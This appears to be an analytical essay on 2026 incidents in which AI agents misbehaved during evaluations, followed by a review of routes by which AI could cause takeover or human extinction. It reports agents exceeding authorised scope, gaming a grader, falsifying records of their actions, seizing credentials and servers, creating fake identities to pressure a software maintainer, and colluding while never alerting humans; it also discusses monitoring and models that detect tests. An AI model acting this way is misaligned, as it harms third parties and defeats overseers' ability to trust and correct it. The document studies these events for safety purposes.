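Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct string for any task, so they did not need Hugging Face to get the answers. However, they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated grader would also check how they got the string, so they looked for ways to deceive the grader. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per attacker.

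| Reason for joining | Attackers, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

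The agents clearly pursued an unintended goal. Their instructions told them to use only the specified weakness, but they worked for days to get a passing grade by other means. A later investigation found that agents often recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the transcripts checked for this, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. Fortune (2026) had reported in July, before these findings, that the AI did not know it was hacking. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may have been right about the motive.

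The agents also acquired a modest amount of power as a means to other goals. They collected credentials and gained control of servers, often without a clear idea of how these would help. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued access and information that might be useful to the group. But one of the main coordinators of the cheating, who had hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, seemed to lose interest in the attack when others found no connection. Another agent gained the ability to delete or restart Hugging Face machines and decided not to use it. A system that valued power for many future purposes would have had more reason to keep what it gained.

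Resistance to correction is the hardest element to find in the July attack. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. At least 20% showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsified entries the investigators found were small experiments, and the reasoning they saw was always about the grader, not human readers. The same methods would still work on records that people read, and the agents altered some of the records the investigators used.

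Some agents also agreed to experiments that were likely to end their runs, because others could learn from the result. That counts against the idea that every capable agent will try to preserve itself, though it is compatible with agents protecting a shared goal. Hardly any of the agents considered telling a human what was happening, and none did.

The investigation has important limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. Their work stopped at 13 July, but OpenAI says agents went on to gain administrator control of one of its research clusters by 19 July, when its security team noticed them. The investigation did not examine whether the agents would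 have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Other tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

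The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and never stopped for that reason. In two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar said 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems.
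- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped without being told to.

Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description is fair for the runs in which the model believed it was in a simulation, but less fair for Opus 4.7's. Mythos 5 also provided a small example of how a task can lead a system to seek resources. It needed an account to publish its package, and an email address to open the account. It sought a phone number to get the email address, and tried to obtain money to pay for the number. No one tried to stop any of the three models, so the incidents provide no evidence of resistance to correction.

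In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts left by an earlier one.

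In the worst run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who maintained the project and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

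This is the closest of the summer's incidents to resistance to correction, because the agent responded to a person's objection with deception. But that person was a stranger defending his project, so the incident doesn't show whether the agent would have deceived AISI's staff if they had told it to stop. No agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. The agent's fake identities gave it a little influence, but as a means of completing the exercise AISI had set.

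In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This behaviour is some evidence of unintended goals, though a model can also exceed its authority by misjudging those limits. It doesn't establish that the model sought power or resisted correction. By mid-November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

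### Early failure, or a test taken too far

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the July attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could recruit later models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take over its research. A reader replied that the explanation might be simpler: the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and hiding information or influencing the grader had become useful ways to do it.

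OpenAI's data support the reader's explanation of what set the agents off. Before the attack, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to appear there than any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times

AISI found that some of its agents behaved badly even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. OpenAI also found that complicated cheating and unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced the cheating. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment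 as of security.

The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of how training produces goals requires only that a system pursue something its developers did not intend, such as a passing grade. Such a system would be far more dangerous if its goal outlasted the test. The July agents' goal was close to Grace's exceptions, since a passing grade would have satisfied it and most of the agents had only days to run.

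The agents' cooperation is the best evidence that goals can spread beyond a single task. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorisation. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and continued. Agents handed unfinished work to successors and helped others even to their own disadvantage. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began because the model had learned from other training to work in groups. If so, useful training produced a dangerous habit that nobody chose, which is more worrying than one agent taking a shortcut.

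OpenAI responded to the attack by quarantining the research model and delaying large training runs, at what it calls significant cost. This comes close to one of the events forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, a costly attempt by developers to disable a system that had sought power. The concerned group had thought this event six times as likely as the sceptics did, so if the July response counts, it favours that group's forecasts of how AI systems would behave by a likelihood ratio of 6. Power-seeking was one of the sceptics' main cruxes, but they had said that such an event would still leave their estimate of the risk far below 1%.

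### Whether a dangerous system needs wants

In a conversation with Yudkowsky recorded in January 2025, Gowers mainly objected that an AI cannot want to kill everyone unless it has wants, and he doubted that AI systems have any. In his October 2026 essay, he says he had offered little more than "level-1" arguments, which occur to people when they first think about a subject and have well-known replies. He had also only recently learned about some of the more disturbing aspects of the July attack.

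The usual reply is that a system can be dangerous without feeling anything. A chess program has no desire to win, but it finds a new route to checkmate when its opponent blocks the old one, and an opponent who expects this will play better. The July agents behaved similarly when they ran into obstacles, and the effect on Hugging Face was the same whether or not they felt any desire for a passing grade.

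The reply does not settle how strong or lasting such "wants" are. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* answers "nothing much". That could be true of systems whose aims come almost entirely from their current task. An agent that attacks a company for three days to pass a test and then stops is dangerous to that company, but a takeover would require it, or its successors, to work towards the same end for months or years. Gowers's old objection is therefore more useful as a question about how far an AI system's aims persist across tasks than as a reason to dismiss the danger.

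### Evidence that developers can correct the behaviour

Some of the agents refused to take part in the July attack. One saw others breaking into Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another asked for permission to email a researcher for access to data, and obeyed when an agent vetoed the idea as manipulation. These limits came from somewhere in the models' training, so developers may be able to strengthen them. However, Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

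OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could cut its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. If, hypothetically, one in a hundred of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack something, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number of attackers from 200 to two. Two could still be enough if they can recruit others. In July, a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

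Monitoring also looks promising. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But that system was not monitoring these tests in July, and OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack, so the claim does not show that the system would catch a new kind of misconduct. This kind of monitoring also depends on agents writing down what they are doing in words that people can follow. The July agents did so, and made little effort to disguise their reasoning even while they falsified records of their actions.

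Detecting unintended behavior helps only if someone acts on it. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published in February, concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It added that these abilities were improving. The July attack does not clearly contradict this judgement. For days the agents did things nobody had authorised, but Hugging Face was able to lock them out and OpenAI to shut them down.

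The same report warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. This weakens the evidence from good behaviour. If a model behaves well in 300 independent test runs, its true rate of misconduct in such tests is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce so clean a record only about 5% of the time:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

If a model can tell that it is being tested, the test may reveal little about what it does elsewhere. Mythos 5 published malicious software after convincing itself that the real internet was a simulation, so a model could also behave worse in a test than in a setting it believed to be real. AISI has not been able to determine when its agents thought their actions had real effects.

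The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that tests still catch some misconduct and that a company will sometimes act on the result. But they can't catch a model that stays within its limits only when it thinks someone is checking. Records of ordinary use avoid part of this problem, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. However, public models have safeguards that were missing from the tests, so these records are better evidence of how the models behave with safeguards than without them.

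## Could an AI system cause human extinction?

An AI system far more capable than today's might be able to kill everyone, but no published work describes a complete route to that outcome. The routes researchers have examined require abilities no current system has shown. Most available measurements concern earlier steps, such as whether AI helps untrained people with laboratory work or can attack computer networks unaided.

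### Why extinction is so much harder than mass death

A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people alive, more than the population of France. Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's 2025 study of the question, says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

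Going from 8 billion people to 80 million means cutting the population tenfold twice. Going from 80 million to nobody takes almost eight more tenfold cuts:

log₁₀(80,000,000) ≈ 7.9

Later cuts to the population would probably also be harder. Survivors would tend to live in remote places, to have isolated themselves, or to be resistant to whatever killed everyone else, so repeating the same attack would kill a smaller share of them. But a small, scattered population would be more vulnerable to natural disasters, so humanity could die out long after an attack that thousands of people survived, though probably too late for a near-term forecast to come true.

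Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat survival as a separate quantity. If *F* is a dangerous process that AI sets off, and *Q* is the probability that humanity avoids extinction once it has begun, the probability of extinction by that route is:

P(*F*) × (1 − *Q*)

Estimating the two factors requires different evidence. An AI system that shut down a country's power grid would raise most people's estimate of P(*F*), but would give them little evidence about *Q*. LEAP's median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is rapid. If one such catastrophe in ten killed everyone, the chance of extinction by that route would be 0.1%.

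### RAND's three routes

Vermeer, working with an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to refute it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. Their question is close to one of the sceptics' main cruxes in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, which was whether the means of killing everyone would exist.

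They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, or AI might deceive officials or gain unauthorised control of the weapons. But even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, they expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter.

The RAND team thought engineered pathogens could probably be almost completely lethal, but communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to find another way to reach them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion on whether pathogens could cause extinction: "we cannot rule out the possibility."

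Deliberate heating of the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. The team calculated that a quantity of these gases smaller than the world's yearly output of plastic could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat but could not say what AI would contribute to it.

That result counts against the view that humanity is too numerous and adaptable to be wiped out. It is much weaker support for forecasts of extinction within ten years, because somebody would have to run a huge chemical industry without being noticed or stopped, and the planet would take time to heat up.

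RAND concluded that extinction by these routes was implausible unless someone deliberately sought it, and that even then the obstacles would be large. It also identified four things an AI would need and judged that an attempt would fail if any one were missing.

| What an AI would need | Nearest public evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | None. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a passing grade |
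| Control of the physical systems that create the threat | Agents have taken over servers, but there is no known case involving weapons or chemical plants |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Agents have invented identities and falsified records, but people still stopped them |
| The ability to survive and operate without people | None. AI still depends on people for chips, electricity and repairs |

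Better software could improve an AI's skill at deception and hacking within months. To operate without people, the AI would also need machines that can mine, build and repair, and these machines take longer to produce.

### Extinction that nobody intends

RAND's conclusion about intent applies only to the three routes it examined. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers a wider range of scenarios, classifies them by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and includes one story for each class.

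| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines come to dominate the economy and politics, and solar panels replace farmland | Most of the people who remain |
| States | Automated defences retaliate against one another until a border dispute becomes a world war | Almost everyone |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one company releases pathogens | Most people |
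| Individuals | People who want humanity to end rehearse an attack with AI in simulated worlds | Most people or everyone |
| AI systems | AI wins a war, builds an economy that does not need people, and uses living things as raw material | Everyone |

The five classes cover every possible case because a killing is either intended or not, and an intention must belong to someone or something. The list is therefore useful for checking whether a safety plan has overlooked a danger, but it doesn't show how likely any class is. Critch and Tsimerman also count the death of "almost all" humans, which is short of extinction. Only the last story clearly ends with nobody alive, and the others would need an explanation of how the remaining survivors die.

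The first story is the hardest to reconcile with RAND's emphasis on intent, because nobody in it plans the deaths. Farming becomes less profitable than supplying machines, and people no longer have the money or votes to prevent the change.

The indifferent superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would kill even isolated communities, without having to hunt for them, if its industry made the whole planet uninhabitable. That industry would have to be enormous. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, robots are commonplace from 2027 and overtake people in almost all remaining work in 2030, and mass starvation follows. Any delay in robotics would delay the later events too.

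### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about such dangers, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objects that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to three routes chosen by people. It also thinks RAND set the wrong test, because conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI that gained control in the same way could kill everyone later, by any means and over any length of time.

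The argument shows that takeover could be far easier than direct extermination. However, the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in the country and could occupy it, and the occupation ended after five years. An AI would need an equivalent of that army, whether robots or people it had hired, persuaded or threatened, and it would have to stay in control. The argument is also weaker support for a forecast of near-term extinction because "any length of time" means the last deaths could come centuries after the takeover.

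Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists five things AI would have to do much better before humanity could lose control of it: plan over long periods, hide its actions, evade oversight, get into real-world systems and resist shutdown. Progress in software could supply most of these abilities, so a forecast of takeover within a few years is easier to defend than a forecast of extinction in the same period.

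### What AI adds in a biology laboratory

The best experiment on physical work is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It tested whether mid-2025 language models helped 153 novices succeed at hands-on biology tasks. Earlier hands-on trials had ten participants or fewer. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published studies, the models did not significantly improve the main outcome but gave a modest benefit at intermediate steps.

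A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect if few novices succeed at all. If 5% would finish the work without AI and 10% with it, the expected difference between groups of about 76 people is about four people, and a standard test would miss it about four times in five. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it does not rule out that they doubled a small success rate.

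AI appears to help much more with work done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study of eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The study had 57 participants and, like the laboratory trial, used models that are now more than a year old.

The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through hands-on practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) identifies another cause from the transcripts of Hong and colleagues' trial, in which the models often gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often, so part of the barrier may already be disappearing.

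A trial of newer models has not resolved the question. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, compares how well Reflection's own model and Kimi K3 helped novices write a plan for a dangerous biological project. It concludes that neither gave material help. But the sample was small, one result was a significant outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Little difference between the two models also would not show that both are useless, since they might help equally.

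Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the higher of which concerns novel weapons. In June 2026 it said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the higher threshold. This is a developer's judgement of its own product. Even a model that crossed the higher threshold might be useful only for a weapon that killed millions of people, which would fall far short of extinction.

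The trials were designed to study human attackers, but how far written advice can guide untrained people also matters for a hostile AI. A system without robots would have to work through people it had hired or deceived, and many of them would lack the necessary skills. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, obtained materials for one, or released a pathogen.

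### What AI can do to a computer network

AI has progressed faster in hacking. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the model's task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, had done the same in 6.3% of runs.

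Those tests and the real intrusions by agents that summer are evidence that AI systems could steal money, data or computing power. According to RAND's analysis, however, hacking alone would not cause human extinction. Even an AI that broke into every nuclear command system would leave survivors. Hacking would threaten extinction only if the AI could use its access to gain lasting control over factories, laboratories and people.

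### Would a smaller disaster come first?

Some of LEAP's forecasters expected warning events to bring protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The panel's other answers suggest that governments might act before a disaster. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a major government restricting an AI system's first release by 2028, while the panel's forecasts imply about a 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters who expected early restrictions cited Anthropic's decision to withhold a Mythos model, while those who expected later ones thought voluntary restraint would replace government action.

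The job of Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab includes stopping AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

For this argument to justify a very low estimate of the risk, warnings would have to be dependable. Suppose a catastrophe would be preceded by a clear warning 80% of the time, and that people would respond well enough in half of those cases. Warnings would then prevent 40% of catastrophes, and a 1% risk would fall to 0.6%. Cutting the risk tenfold would require both steps to work about 95% of the time:

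0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90

The events of 2026 support the first step better than the second. AI agents visibly misbehaved long before they were capable of threatening humanity, which suggests that dangerous tendencies may not stay hidden until systems become that capable. But an OpenAI team noticed some of this behaviour in May, and the company still failed to prevent the attack in July.

The response would also have to work on a more capable system than the one that provided the warning. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that switching off an AI requires people to recognise the danger, find every copy, have the authority to act, and manage without the system afterwards. A rule about public releases would do little against a model already running inside the company that built it. Disease surveillance depends less on how capable the AI is or where it runs, because it can detect an outbreak regardless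 of who or what caused it.

### How long AI will need people

RAND's researchers agree with Richards and colleagues that AI would need people for some time. In RAND's analysis, a pandemic severe enough to threaten extinction would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure AI now runs on, so a system that needed to survive would have to wait until machines could replace people.

A system indifferent to its own survival could attack while it still depended on people, and some of the July agents did agree to experiments that were likely to end their runs. However, such a system would probably stop working before it could reach the last isolated survivors. Dependence on people is therefore a good reason to doubt extinction within a few years and a weaker reason to doubt it over a century, but it offers little protection against mass death.

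How long the protection lasts depends largely on robots. A separate RAND paper raises the possibility that millions of them could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", but adds that existing security practices could reduce the danger if manufacturers and owners applied them properly. A robot that can carry boxes or clean floors may not be able to repair a chip factory, so the number of robots in use is a poor measure of how close machines are to not needing people.

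### Routes that present tests cannot reveal

People who compare a superintelligence to a chess grandmaster argue that it would get around all of these obstacles by routes no human has thought of. They conclude that neither RAND's study nor tests of weaker systems can show that humanity is safe.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish observed mechanisms from plausible extrapolations, and both from existential outcomes, which are furthest from direct evidence. This reply involves all three. AI systems have been observed finding methods their developers did not foresee, as the July agents did when they turned a shared server into a message board. A reasonable extrapolation is that more capable systems will find better ones. The claim that one of those methods would kill everyone is about an existential outcome, and it also assumes that such a method exists and that an AI could find it and carry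 it out without long experiments that people would notice.

Surprising feats by current AI systems provide almost no evidence for those assumptions. We would be about as likely to see an AI find an unexpected way into a server whether or not a superintelligence could overcome the physical obstacles to extinction. The same is true of clever mathematical proofs, which require little more than thinking and computing.

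The lack of a known route to extinction should not reassure sceptics much either. RAND's three researchers examined only three routes. They judged one a true extinction threat and could not rule out another. Their failure to find a fast, reliable route is some evidence that none is easy to find, but a superintelligence could search far more thoroughly.

More useful evidence would show how far intelligence can replace physical skill, materials and time. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend studying such intermediate steps because researchers cannot run an experiment whose outcome is human extinction. They suggest measuring how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and how often they then stop it.

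Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with 2026 models would test the physical bottleneck more directly. Novices should now do much better if the models' mistakes were the main obstacle, but only about as well as before if it was a lack of hands-on skill. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models. A large improvement would weaken the argument from physical bottlenecks, though helping a novice through a laboratory procedure is a far smaller task than reaching every isolated community on Earth.
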